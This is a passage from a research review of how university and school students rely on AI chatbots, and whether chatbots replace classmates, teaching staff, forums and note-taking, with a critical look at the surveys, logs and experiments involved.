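Students with higher cognitive reliance reported more benefits, such as saving time and getting unstuck. Students with higher early reliance reported more academic benefits, including better grades, but also more harm, including lower motivation and weaker critical thinking. These associations held when Manikonda and colleagues adjusted for students' other answers. The associations suggest that when students turn to AI matters as well as how much they rely on it, although the students judged the benefits and harms themselves.

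The researchers counted "not applicable" as 2.5, the middle of the scale, so a student who never used AI and ticked "not applicable" for every early-reliance question would score above the class average of 2.22. One of those questions is how often AI explains concepts better than the instructor. A student with a poor lecturer could truthfully answer "often" without relying on AI much.

Early reliance was associated with more harm among students who scored high on "evaluation literacy", but not among students who scored low. Six of the eight questions behind that score ask how important students think it is to check AI's output, so high scorers aren't necessarily better at checking it. Students who care about checking may simply be quicker to notice when AI is harming them.

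### Working with the student or for the student

Contractor and Reyes studied reliance by looking at the tasks students give to AI. They asked Middlebury students how often they used it for ten academic tasks. A year later, they asked 51 undergraduates and 50 college instructors from elsewhere whether AI mostly works with the student on each task (which they call augmentation) or does the work for the student (automation). A task's augmentation score is the percentage who said AI mostly works with the student, with the two groups weighted equally.

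Explaining concepts scored 62.3 and summarising texts 21.6. These were also the two most common uses. Among AI users, 85.1% used it to explain concepts and 79.1% to summarise texts, so many students must do both. Far fewer (25.2%) said they used AI to write essays. Average usage across all ten tasks was about the same whether Contractor and Reyes gave more weight to augmentation (54.3%) or automation (51.5%).

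Contractor and Reyes acknowledge that the score describes a task, not how a particular student does it. A student who has AI summarise an article to check her own notes counts as automating, while one who asks for an "explanation" of a homework problem and copies it out counts as augmenting. The raters also disagreed with each other, and more than a third said that AI does the work for the student even when it explains a concept. Across the ten tasks, instructors were less likely than students to see AI as working with the student (39.8% against 48.8%).

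Researchers at the University of Southern California asked more directly about purpose in a survey of about 1,000 American college students. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (McQuiston, 2025) reports that most used AI for executive help, meaning quick answers, but students whose professors encouraged thoughtful use were more likely to use it to learn. The university's announcement gives no percentage for "most". *How Students and Teachers Worldwide are Adapting to AI* (Price, 2025) reproduces the report's summary, which adds that executive help was more common among students who avoided their peers or trusted AI.

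The claim about professors is less certain than it sounds. *Investigating the Drivers of Generative AI Help-Seeking*, a conference paper that appears to use the same survey, examined students' intentions. Encouragement from professors was associated with a stronger sense that using AI was normal and approved of, but neither that sense nor students' attitudes to AI significantly predicted whether they intended to seek quick answers or understanding.

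### Reading the conversations

Chat logs don't depend on a student's memory or honesty. Handa and colleagues at Anthropic analysed academic conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, and Contractor and Reyes cite their results. The largest category, at 39.3% of conversations, was "designing practice questions, editing essays, or summarizing academic material", followed by "technical explanations or solutions for academic assignments" at 33.5%.

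These categories are too broad to measure reliance. A student who asks for practice questions probably wants to learn, while one who asks for an edited essay may just want a better essay. The category "explanations or solutions" combines the two kinds of help that researchers who study help-seeking try hardest to distinguish.

The percentages are also shares of conversations, not students. If nine students each have one conversation asking Claude for an explanation, and a tenth student has 91 conversations asking for finished answers, then 91% of the conversations are requests for answers, but they all come from 10% of the students.

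Even a full transcript may not show what a student wanted. A student who types "Solve 2x² − 7x + 3 = 0 and show the steps" might be planning to copy the solution, checking her own, or stuck after 20 minutes of trying. If she then asks why the formula divides by 4, she is probably trying to understand it, but if she asks nothing more, she may have either copied the answer or understood it.

Each company also has data only on its own product. At Middlebury, 88.1% of AI users used the free version of ChatGPT and fewer than 5% used Claude, so Claude's users may not be typical. Ammari and colleagues studied ChatGPT logs from undergraduates at another American university. Those students volunteered their logs, and students with embarrassing logs were presumably less likely to share them.

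### A worked case: trust, routine use and engagement

A survey can find a strong relationship between AI use and poor study habits without showing what causes it. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The students rated their trust in AI, how routinely they used it in coursework, and three habits of mind: reflection (noticing gaps in one's own understanding), need for understanding (wanting to know why a method works) and critical thinking (questioning evidence and considering alternatives).

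Students who trusted AI more used it more. For each standard deviation of extra use, students' self-reported scores were 0.66 SD lower for reflection, 0.41 SD lower for critical thinking and 0.21 SD lower for need for understanding. The pattern was similar for newer and more advanced students, and for those with more and less experience of AI. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest there may be a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who hand their thinking over to AI become less able to do it themselves and so hand over more.

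Their data cannot show that cycle, because they surveyed each student once. They assumed on theoretical grounds that AI use affects engagement, but engagement could instead affect AI use. A student who never cared why a formula works has little reason not to let a chatbot apply it. *When Do Students Seek AI Help?* gives this explanation some support, since its students turned to AI mainly when they felt they knew little about a topic. The Middlebury grades also support it. Most of that survey's seniors finished their first year before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have lowered their first-year grades. AI use and engagement may each affect the other, as a cycle would require.

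The same students also rated both their AI use and their study habits in the same sitting, which can distort the correlation between the two. Students who want to seem diligent may understate their AI use and overstate how much they reflect. If enough students do this, AI use will correlate with less reflection even if AI has no effect. By contrast, students who agree with every statement will score high on both, which partly hides any real negative correlation.

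Choudhuri and colleagues checked for shared bias by testing whether a single factor could account for most of the variation in students' answers. It explained 26.6%, below the usual warning level of 50%. This rules out a bias that dominated the whole survey, but a moderate one could pass the test. The estimate for how trust is linked to reflection through AI use is −0.39, which falls outside its confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45, so at least one of these published figures is wrong.

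The survey by Choudhuri and colleagues also didn't test skill. It provides good evidence that students who use AI routinely describe themselves as less engaged, but it doesn't show whether they can do less on their own. Students may be right that they reflect less, or they may have started judging themselves more harshly because a chatbot's answers look so polished. In their writing experiment, Fan and colleagues found that less reflection doesn't always mean less learning.

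### Which way the errors push

Contractor and Reyes compared their survey with the Claude and ChatGPT logs and found broadly the same uses near the top. This supports the survey's findings about what students use AI for, but not about how many students use it in those ways, because the logs came from other students and Anthropic's counted conversations rather than students. To check the survey properly, researchers would have to compare each student's answers with that student's own usage records.

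Embarrassment probably leads students to underreport their AI use, especially the uses closest to cheating. Contractor and Reyes found that 66.4% of Dartmouth students said they frequently used AI to explain difficult concepts, and that students guessed 72.3% of their peers did. For drafting essays, the figures were 17.0% and 63.4%. The true figure for essays could be well below 63%, since students can also overestimate their peers' use. Reiter and colleagues surveyed university students with a method designed to make honesty easier, and estimated that 16% had used AI in an exam or assignment without disclosing it.

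Fear of misconduct charges can change what students do as well as what they report. A frightened student who says she barely uses AI may be telling the truth, but that doesn't show she has learned to manage without it. She might go back to it as soon as the rules relax.

Other errors push estimates up. "Have you ever" questions do this, and so does counting conversations, because it gives the heaviest users too much weight. Vague frequency words can push estimates either way. Self-selection can too, because both enthusiasts and worriers have reasons to answer a survey about AI. Only 26.8% of Middlebury's students began Contractor and Reyes's survey. The researchers weighted the answers so that each major counted in proportion to its size, but this cannot correct for students within a major who ignored the email because AI didn't interest them.

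A bigger sample doesn't correct for underreporting. Kapoor, writing for the University of California, describes a survey by Igor Chirikov and colleagues of more than 95,000 students at 20 public universities, which included questions about cheating with AI. With that many responses, chance has very little effect on the estimate, but if students understate their cheating, the estimate will still be too low.

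### What a good measure would combine

For a better measure, researchers would start by asking a student for numbers over a set period, such as how many of last week's problems she took to AI and how many of those she had tried first. With her permission, they would compare her answers with logs from every AI tool she uses. They would go through a few conversations with her within a day or two, while she still remembered why she asked. They would also record where else she went for help and how long she spent on each problem, which some learning platforms already log.

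Researchers would keep all of these data from a student's teachers, so that she could answer honestly without penalty. They would also repeat the measurements during the year, because each student's reliance varies. *When Do Students Seek AI Help?* attributes almost half the variation in AI use to stable differences between students and the rest to changes within the same student from one trial to the next.

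Few students would agree to so much monitoring, and those who did might behave better than usual while it lasted. Supervised tests without AI at the beginning and end of the study are the most important part to keep. With only a final test, researchers can't distinguish a student who was already weak when she started using a chatbot from one who became weak by using it.

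## Whether chatbots replace classmates, teaching staff and course forums

Students' questions to other people are better documented than most study habits, because course forums store every post and some departments log every office-hour visit. Researchers have used these records alongside surveys and interviews about whom students turn to when they are stuck.

### Whom students say they ask

*The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (Hou, Mettille and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 47 computing students at North American universities between July and October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Sixteen (34%) never used ChatGPT for help. *The Evolving Usage of GenAI by Computing Students* (Hou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the survey with 48 other students in the summer of 2024, and three (6%) never used ChatGPT or a similar tool. AI had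 risen from fourth to second among students' sources of help, just behind online search.

Hou and colleagues also report a slight decline in reliance on peers and instructors. The decline is clearest for very frequent contact. In 2023, 32% of students asked friends for help at least daily, against 19% a year later. But if we add up everyone who used each source at least weekly, most contact with people held steady or grew:

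| Used for help at least weekly | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or similar | 43% | 79% |
| Friends | 66% | 73% |
| Class forum | 55% | 63% |
| Teaching assistants | 40% | 48% |
| Instructors | 45% | 44% |

The surveys covered fewer than 50 students a year, so only the change for ChatGPT is too large to put down to chance. The share of students who never asked an instructor rose from 19% to 29%, the most worrying figure for contact with people, but that is a difference of five students. The surveys are good evidence that computing students took up AI quickly, but only weak evidence that they used it in place of other people.

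By spring 2025 the rise of AI as a source of help seemed to have levelled off, at least in the Netherlands. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 410 computing students at 23 Dutch high schools, vocational colleges and research universities, asking them to rank where they looked for help in one course. Vocational college and university students ranked online search first, while high school students ranked friends and classmates first. AI ranked below both search and friends. University students' rankings had barely changed since a similar survey a year earlier.

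Students can ask other people for help less often even if the ranking of their sources of help stays the same. Suppose a student used to take ten questions a week to friends, five to AI and two to a lecturer, and now takes six to friends, five to AI and one to the lecturer. The order hasn't changed, but the student now asks people seven questions a week instead of twelve.

Students' use of AI in general also kept growing after that survey. Tyton Partners, an education consulting firm, surveys students and staff at American colleges every year. Its *Time for Class 2025* (2025) found that 42% of students used AI at least weekly. *Time for Class 2026* (2026), based on answers from April and May 2026, found that more than half did, and that 32% used it daily.

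### Students who say AI keeps them away

In April 2024, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues invited every Harvard undergraduate to take a survey that asked directly whether AI was displacing other ways of studying (*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, 2024). They received 326 responses and kept the 273 that passed a reading-comprehension check. Of these students, 87.5% used AI. Around a quarter of the AI users said they went to office hours less often because AI was available. Similar shares said they asked course staff for help less often and completed less of the required reading. Very few said they went to fewer lectures.

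But the students had to judge from memory how AI had changed their habits, and someone who stopped visiting office hours because they had a busy semester could easily blame ChatGPT.

The figure of a quarter is also hard to convert into a number of lost visits, because it doesn't show whether a student skips one visit a year or all of them, or how many students went in the first place. If half of the AI users had never been to office hours, the quarter who now go less would be half of those who used to go. Computer science students were also overrepresented in the sample, and they may have more questions that a chatbot can answer.

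If students use AI mainly to get questions answered, it makes sense that it has almost no effect on lectures. A student with a particular problem can take it to a chatbot instead of office hours, but a lecture covers things the student has not yet thought to ask about.

Students who are struggling badly may still prefer a person. D2L, which contributed to Tyton's research, says that 84% of students turn to people, such as an instructor or their peers, when they are struggling. The figure comes from ContentEngine's *New Research Data Reveals that Faculty Workload can Drop with Daily AI*, a repost of a D2L release that appears to describe Tyton's 2025 survey. D2L's *Students Are Using ChatGPT Less for Academic Help* reports that the share of students using ChatGPT for academic support fell from 30% in 2024 to 17% in 2025, though some of the fall may reflect students moving to other AI tools.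 D2L's figures deserve less weight than Tyton's own because the company sells learning software to colleges.

The 84% is still plausible. Common Sense Media's survey of American teenagers also found that, when stuck, far more of them turn first to a teacher, parent or friend than to an AI app. But a question about struggling makes students think of the worst moments of a course. A student could truthfully report both that he would see the lecturer about a failed midterm and that he has stopped asking her about error messages.

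### What course records show

The broadest records come from Duke University. *Connecting Computing Students’ External Help Resource Preferences and Internal Help Resource Usage* (Ko and Stephens-Martinez, 2026) covers 26 offerings of four computing courses between 2021 and 2025, with 3,921 enrolments in total. It compares students' stated preferences for help from outside the course with logs of how often they used two kinds of help inside it. Over those years, students came to prefer outside help more and used course help less, but only in some of the courses.

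Individual students who preferred outside help used course help substantially less. This could be because AI is replacing teaching assistants, or because some students who have always avoided teaching assistants now go to a chatbot instead. The strength of the link varied with the course and the kind of help, and "outside help" includes sources other than AI.

Ko's dissertation, *Computing Students' Help-Seeking Approaches and Behavior Throughout the Curriculum* (2026), also reports a "non-universal" decline in the use of course help, in a larger set of records covering 47 offerings of eight courses at two universities and 6,115 enrolments. Students' accounts of the order in which they use forums, office hours and other course help mostly matched the logs. This gives some reason to trust surveys about course help, although students have more reason to be embarrassed about using a chatbot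 than about visiting office hours.

A decline is easiest to see in a single large course at Virginia Tech. Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, give the enrolment, forum posts and office-hour visits for a programming course on data structures. Dividing the totals by enrolment gives the rate per student:

| Semester | Students | Forum posts per student | Office-hour visits per student |
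|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 433 | 1.9 | no record |
| Autumn 2023 | 619 | 2.0 | no record |
| Spring 2024 | 571 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 597 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 442 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Forum posts per student fell by 65% between autumn 2023 and spring 2025. Office-hour visits per student fell by 49% between spring 2024 and spring 2025. Posts had almost halved by autumn 2024, but students were still visiting office hours nearly as often as before, and visits didn't drop until a semester later.

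That order fits the idea that students first gave AI the questions that were easiest to type. Someone who can write a question clearly enough for a forum can paste the same text into a chatbot and get a reply in seconds. A student who can't yet say what is wrong with her program may need a teaching assistant to look at it with her. But by 2025, chatbots had become much better at finding errors in long programs, so students had less need to describe the problem precisely. This is only one interpretation of a short series from one course.

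Office-hour visits rose to 3.1 per student in autumn 2025, when the instructors began allowing AI and changed the tests. Students who wanted to look through a marked test now had to do so in office hours. At the spring rate, the class of 442 would have made about 1,060 visits, but it made 1,350. If a third of the students came in to look at each of their two tests, that would account for all 290 extra visits. Visits were still well below the 4.3 per student of the previous autumn.

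Ellis and colleagues caution that they had no control group and cannot say what caused the changes. Their records also begin in spring 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so nobody can check whether posting was already falling before students had chatbots.

Evidence from Berkeley links an AI tool more directly to a drop in forum posts. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built the 61A Bot, an AI tutor that gave hints about errors but withheld solutions, for a large introductory programming course. They put it inside the program that students already used to check their homework. Qiao, Denny and Giacaman (2024), in *Oversight in Action*, report that over more than 100,000 interactions, posts on the course forum fell notably and students finished their homework faster. The timing of the bot's introduction makes it a more likely cause than a general change in students' habits.

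The Berkeley result matters because the tool was designed to teach. Withholding answers may protect students' practice, but it doesn't keep them on the forum, since a good hint from a bot can replace one from a classmate.

### Friends who pass on ChatGPT's answer

Counting the questions students ask can miss changes in what happens after they ask. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities between June and October 2024. Eight used AI daily, seven used it occasionally, and two did not use it. Thirteen of the 17 described AI coming between students who asked for help and students who gave it.

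Friends sometimes sent students to the chatbot. One first-year student said that if you admit you are struggling, someone will probably reply, "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead." Other friends asked ChatGPT themselves and passed on the answer. A fourth-year student described doing this for classmates, who thanked her warmly for help she felt she hadn't given. Another student, who had never used AI, noticed that when she asked friends for a push in the right direction, they now sent her AI-generated code.

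If surveyed, that last student would truthfully say that she asks friends for help and never uses AI. But her friends' help no longer includes another student's way of thinking about the problem. A daily user said "AI will only give you Times New Roman," comparing human programming styles to handwriting.

Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their learning community, such as greater isolation. One student said her classes still had group chats on Discord, a messaging platform, but hardly anyone talked in them because ChatGPT answered most questions. Another stopped browsing the course forum and group chats once she used ChatGPT more. She had been reading other people's questions, so a count of posts would not show that she had stopped.

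Students also described gains. Two said that AI kept them from being stuck for long stretches, and one said he now spent more time on the programming he enjoyed. Another student liked not having to judge whether the person she was asking was in a hurry. But seven students mentioned shame or stigma about using AI, including fear of looking lazy or stupid.

These interviews show how AI can change a friendship or a study group, but not how often it does. Hou and colleagues call the changes anecdotal and do not generalise from them. The interviewers asked students whether AI had affected their social interactions, which invites people to think of examples. Students also found it easier to see the change in others. One said that his peers had become less social and asked each other fewer questions, but that he had changed "only a little bit".

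The students' memories of life before chatbots are also an unreliable baseline. Students in their fourth year in 2024 would normally have started in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted campus life, and first-year students had started after ChatGPT was released.

Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues considered these interviews when they analysed their Dutch survey, but saw no clear evidence of the same erosion. They suggest that the American students may have studied in a more competitive climate or had more exposure to AI. The difference in method also matters, because a ranking of help sources would not distinguish friends who explained a problem themselves from friends who forwarded ChatGPT's explanation.

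### Strangers on Reddit

If AI makes people stop asking each other questions, the number of questions on public advice sites should fall. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, looked for this decline on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities. They chose 26 communities where people ask factual questions on subjects such as tax, law, computer repair and learning Python. They compared these with 90 hobby communities, on subjects such as knitting and houseplants, where people mostly share projects and chat.

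The study used difference-in-differences, comparing posts from December 2021 through May 2022 with posts from the same six months a year later, just after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the factual communities rose by 5.1% relative to those in the hobby communities. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so the result is compatible with no change but not with a large decline.

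Studies of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had found such a decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity fell by 25%, and Xue and colleagues estimated an average fall of 14%. Ibrahim and Zaki offer two explanations for the disagreement, and both may be right.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with other websites, so anything else that went wrong only at Stack Overflow would count as an effect of ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki show that existing trends can also mislead. They repeated their own analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and the average result for the factual communities was close to zero, as it should be. In the communities for idle curiosity, such as the one where people ask for simple explanations, posts fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release. This is weak evidence of replacement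 because posts there had already been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years.

The other explanation is that the sites differ. Stack Overflow strictly limits what people may ask, so someone with a borderline question has a good reason to try a chatbot first. Reddit is more relaxed, and people may go there for the judgement of someone who has been through the same thing.

Post counts could also hold steady if AI-written posts replaced human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki checked for this using software that estimates how machine-like a text is. By 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts had grown by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points more in the factual communities than in the hobby ones. Hiding even the 8.3% decline that Gao and Hahn had reported for Reddit advice communities would take a difference of about 5 points. The uncertainty ranges for some of these estimates extend beyond 5 points,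 so a hidden decline is unlikely but not ruled out.

The main comparison ends six months after ChatGPT's release, when many students had not yet started using it. A longer comparison, running to late 2025, shows a 24% rise in posts to the factual communities. But Google changed how it used and displayed Reddit's content in that period, so the rise is weak evidence about AI's effect.

It is unclear how far this applies to students, since only a few of the 26 communities deal with anything taught in a course. Koonchanok, whose work Ibrahim and Zaki cite, studied a Reddit community for test preparation and found no decline, and a rise in one kind of help-seeking, but had no comparison group. Reddit users also post under pseudonyms, so they can ask a basic question without a classmate or lecturer knowing. Ibrahim and Zaki say that replacement may work differently where asking harms people's reputations.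 It often does on a course forum, where the questions also tend to be technical, with definite answers, like those on Stack Overflow. Reddit's steady numbers therefore don't contradict the fall at Virginia Tech.

They do weaken the broader claim that people given a chatbot will stop asking each other questions. The curiosity communities also show that a decline in activity is weak evidence of a chatbot effect without data on the earlier trend.

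### Other reasons students might ask less

Total forum posts at Virginia Tech fell by 73% between autumn 2023 and spring 2025, while posts per student fell by 65%. Smaller classes therefore explain only a small part of the decline, unless students in smaller classes have less to ask.

Staffing is harder to rule out. If a course cuts its teaching assistants' hours, queues lengthen and visits fall whether or not anyone uses AI. Ellis and colleagues give the number of teaching assistants only for autumn 2025, when 18 served 442 students. Long queues could also push students towards AI. One student told Hou and colleagues in 2023 that the line for hard classes was too long. AI use would then be a response to the shortage of help as well as a reason for fewer visits.

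A course's rules on AI can also keep students away from teaching staff. Until autumn 2025 the Virginia Tech course did not permit students to use AI, so a student with AI-written code had a reason to avoid a teaching assistant who might ask how it worked. Allowing AI may have brought some students back, which would fit the rise in visits that autumn, but the new test reviews could explain the rise equally well. In Tyton's 2026 survey of American colleges, instructors who had redesigned their assessments around AI fared at least 10 percentage points better on attendance problems than those who had gone back to handwritten exams. Instructors who redesign a course may be more engaging teachers anyway, so the policy may not be the cause.

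Post-pandemic habits are the most popular alternative explanation. eCampus News' *Digital innovation and human connection are reshaping higher ed* (2025), which summarises Tyton's 2025 survey, reports that instructors still struggle to get students to attend class, five years after the pandemic forced teaching online. The survey also found that students were becoming more interested in face-to-face and hybrid classes, which doesn't suggest that they had lost interest in being around other people.

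AI also explains the timing at Virginia Tech better than the pandemic does. In 2023, students were still writing about two posts each. Posting fell steeply in autumn 2024, after the share of computing students who never used ChatGPT had dropped from 34% to 6%, according to Hou and colleagues. A habit formed in lockdown should have shown up sooner. But many other things changed between 2023 and 2024, including the students.

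Ko and Stephens-Martinez found that course help fell in only some Duke courses, although the pandemic and ChatGPT reached all of them. This pattern is hard to explain by anything that affected all students alike. Perhaps chatbots were more useful in the courses where help fell, or those courses changed their staff, deadlines or homework. Researchers could begin to separate these possibilities by comparing courses where AI can do most of the homework with courses where it can't, much as Ibrahim and Zaki compared tax advice with knitting.

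AI has probably replaced some questions to teaching staff and course forums in computing courses. The Harvard students said it had, activity on Berkeley's forum fell after a bot was introduced, and the decline at Virginia Tech is too large for enrolment to explain. The size of the effect is much less certain and clearly varies between courses. The evidence on whether AI replaces help from classmates comes mainly from interviews. Nearly all of this evidence comes from computing, where students adopted AI early and chatbots are especially capable, so the effect may well be smaller in a history seminar.

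### Which contacts mattered

Forum posts could fall sharply with little loss of learning if AI mostly took over the quick questions. A student loses little by asking a chatbot with access to the syllabus whether a deadline is at noon or midnight, and teaching staff save time. Even before ChatGPT, computing students took quick technical questions to the internet and saved conceptual ones for classmates and instructors, according to research by Doebling and Kazerouni that Hou and colleagues cite.

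Some students still divide their questions among course staff, forums and AI. In autumn 2025, Ellis and colleagues analysed essays in which 198 Virginia Tech students described how they had tackled a difficult project. Many had used AI to understand instructions or find errors, but they mostly advised future students to see the course staff. One suggested the forum for quick clarifications, office hours for questions about design, and AI for rephrasing the instructions. However, students had some reason to praise the teaching assistants, who graded the essays.

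But students don't use AI only for quick questions. In the 2023 survey, they ranked ChatGPT about level with friends and forums for learning new concepts, though behind online search and instructors. Explaining concepts is now among students' most common uses of AI.

A forum also helps students who read it but never post. If many students at Virginia Tech never started a thread, as was true at Duke, most of the lost posts probably came from a minority who posted often, and the typical student lost the chance to read them. When a student asks a chatbot why a loop never ends, classmates with the same bug don't see the reply.

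Teaching staff don't see those questions either. Qiao and colleagues report that the Berkeley team listed this as a limitation of the bot, since instructors could see less of what students found difficult. A lecturer who reads 20 posts about the same error can explain it again the next day. If those 20 students ask a chatbot instead, she may not learn of the problem until the exam, unless she gets a summary of their questions from the chatbot.

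Some evidence suggests that posting questions helps the student who posts. Qiao and colleagues cite a study by Newby and colleagues in which students who actively posted questions did better in an introductory programming course than students who didn't. Keen students probably post more, so this result doesn't show what a quiet student would gain by posting. But writing a clear question forces students to work out what they don't understand, and some students do the same when they write to a chatbot.

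The argument that students lose more than academic help rests on belonging, the feeling of being an accepted part of a college. In Tyton Partners' *Listening to Learners* (2025), students who felt they belonged were more likely to say they would stay enrolled, with a moderate correlation of 0.32 among first-year students. The survey did not test whether using AI lowers belonging. The University of Southern California found a link between avoiding peers and asking AI for quick answers, but this may only mean that students with nobody to ask turn to AI.

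Students also don't necessarily feel less cared for when they use forums and office hours less. At Virginia Tech, students' average rating of how much their instructor cared about them rose from 4.7 to 5.3 out of 6 between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, while forum posts and office-hour visits per student fell. Ellis and colleagues think that test retakes and a less punitive approach to AI may have raised the ratings. Only about half the students answered in each semester, and the questions were about instructors, so the ratings don't measure friendships between students.

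Some students already got little help from other people, so chatbots had little to replace. *Listening to Learners* found that fewer than one in ten students used certain support services that over 90% of colleges offer. Among students who knew about support but didn't use it, about 30% cited inconvenient hours or access, and about 30% cited stigma or discomfort. A chatbot is available at any hour, and students can use it without asking anyone they know for help.

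Unplanned contact with other people would be the hardest kind for chatbots to replace, because students wouldn't think to ask a chatbot for advice they don't know they need. A second-year student told Hou and colleagues that you pick up things you weren't looking for when you talk with people, and a fourth-year said that a friend's passion for a project had made her want to try similar work. Older students worried that newcomers no longer met anyone who could tell them how the field works. One daily user said that a student who stays alone may never hear which opportunities exist or how to improve a résumé, and that relying on ChatGPT made it easier for him to stay in his room.

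## Whether chatbots replace lecture notes, readings and web search

Most of the evidence on written resources comes from asking students what they use, or from experiments that assign them one resource or another, because researchers often can't observe whether students have stopped reading the textbook. A decline in forum use is easier to measure because posts can be counted.

### How students divide their work

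Stephenson and Armstrong added two questions on this to their 2026 survey of British undergraduates. One was "Which of the following options best captures how you typically work with generative AI?"

| Answer | Share of students |
|---|---|
| "I mostly use traditional sources and rarely use generative AI" | 13% |
| "I use both generative AI and traditional sources, but I use traditional sources more" | 21% |
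| "I use an equal balance of generative AI and traditional sources" | 29% |
| "I use both generative AI and traditional sources, but I use AI more" | 29% |
| "I mostly use generative AI and rarely use traditional sources" | 8% |

Slightly more students lean towards AI (37%) than towards traditional sources (34%), but only 8% don't regularly use traditional sources. Some of that 8% may rarely have opened a textbook even before chatbots, and there are no earlier answers to compare because the question is new. The question also groups webpages with lecture notes, so a student who has replaced Google with ChatGPT but still studies the lecture slides could give the same answer as one who still uses Google but has stopped studying the slides.

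The other question was "How often do you use AI to discover and understand traditional sources?" Of the students, 18% answered daily, 53% weekly, 20% monthly, 3% yearly and 7% never. So about seven in ten use AI at least weekly to discover and understand the sources it is supposed to be replacing. But "discover and understand" is broad enough to cover a student who asks AI to find an article and then reads it, and probably also one who reads only AI's explanation.

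Students may use chatbots alongside other sources of help because they trust them for different things. In *Understanding Programming Students' Help-Seeking Preferences in the Era of Generative AI* (Penney, Acharya and colleagues, 2025), a study from Northern Arizona University, 20 novice programmers studied an assigned topic, ten with ChatGPT and ten with a human tutor over Discord. The students liked ChatGPT's speed and convenience, but its uneven accuracy made them reluctant to rely on it for entirely new topics. They generally preferred instructors and tutors for learning, and reserved ChatGPT for low-stakes situations and for common or introductory topics.

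A sample of twenty students can suggest a reason for mixing resources but is too small to show how common that reason is. This reason, that chatbots make mistakes, is also getting weaker. The share of British undergraduates who told HEPI that false results made them less likely to use AI fell from 51% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. If students keep using textbooks and tutors mainly because chatbots make mistakes, they will have less reason to do so as the mistakes become rarer.

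### Replacing a text or working on it

Suppose a biology student has 30 pages to read on the immune system. If she asks a chatbot for a one-page summary and never opens the chapter, the chatbot has replaced the text. She could instead use it to study the text, by reading the chapter, taking notes and having the chatbot quiz her on them.

A student who has a chatbot quiz her on her lecture notes can end up using them more. She needs notes to get the quiz, which gives her a new reason to write them. If she gets three questions out of ten wrong, she has three specific things to look up. Without the quiz, she might have had to reread all her notes, and might well not have done so. She also needs the notes to check whether the chatbot marked her fairly.

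But the same student can easily go back to using the chatbot in place of her notes. Once she has uploaded them, she can ask it what they contain instead of reading them, and she may eventually let it write them too.

Survey categories often combine students who use AI instead of reading with those who use it alongside reading. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 38% of undergraduates had used AI for "summarising, note-taking or quizzing university textbooks", the second most common use in the survey, but students in either group could choose that answer.

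### Lecture notes

The clearest evidence on note-taking comes from *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, which reports an experiment with 14- and 15-year-olds in seven English schools. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues recruited 405 pupils in 2024 and analysed results for 344. The pupils took notes on written passages, so the findings apply to lectures only by analogy.

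Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Every pupil studied one passage using only a chatbot. For the other, 184 pupils took notes without a chatbot, and 160 had both a chatbot and a notepad. The researchers randomised both the groups and the order. Nobody told the pupils about the test, which came three days later.

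| Method compared with chatbot alone | Part of the test | Chatbot alone | Other method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Facts from the text (out of 20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | +0.44 SD |
| Notes | Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | +0.38 SD |
| Notes | Free recall (out of 50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | +0.21 SD |
| Chatbot and notes | Facts from the text (out of 20) | 8.95 | 9.68 | +0.13 SD |
| Chatbot and notes | Comprehension (out of 12) | 3.80 | 4.11 | +0.14 SD |
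| Chatbot and notes | Free recall (out of 50) | 4.32 | 4.20 | −0.02 SD |

A plus sign means pupils did better with the other method than with the chatbot alone. Every difference except the last was larger than chance would normally produce. Kreijkes and colleagues calculated the effects from the spread of the differences between each pupil's two scores. Using the ordinary spread of scores gives similar results for notes (0.48, 0.36 and 0.21 SD).

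Pupils who had both tools gained less, and copying may explain why. Their notes were about as long as those of pupils without a chatbot (104 words against 101 on average). But for a quarter of those with both tools, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's answers, and for one in six the overlap was above 90%. A teacher who checked only whether pupils had taken notes would have missed that the chatbot had replaced much of their own writing.

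The experiment provides little evidence about using AI to work on notes, because only 39 of the 4,929 messages that pupils sent to the chatbot asked for help with studying or remembering, such as a quiz. Pupils mostly wanted more information. One, for example, asked why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. The test covered only the passages, so pupils got no credit for what they learned beyond them.

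The study also had no group that only read the passages. Pupils did better with notes than with the chatbot, but the chatbot may still have helped them more than reading alone, or it may have distracted them. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already dated in 2024. Pupils also had more practice with notes, since about half often or always took them when reading for school and only about 15% used a chatbot that often.

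Among the pupils who tried both methods separately, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred taking notes. On average, they also rated the chatbot as more helpful for understanding and learning the text. If they follow those preferences at home, many will replace note-taking with a chatbot, even though note-taking worked better.

### Assigned readings and textbooks

About a quarter of the AI users in the 2024 Harvard survey said they read less because of AI. One British undergraduate told HEPI's pollsters that AI had become an alternative to "going to the library or communicating with others for research". Another said AI had made independent research less likely.

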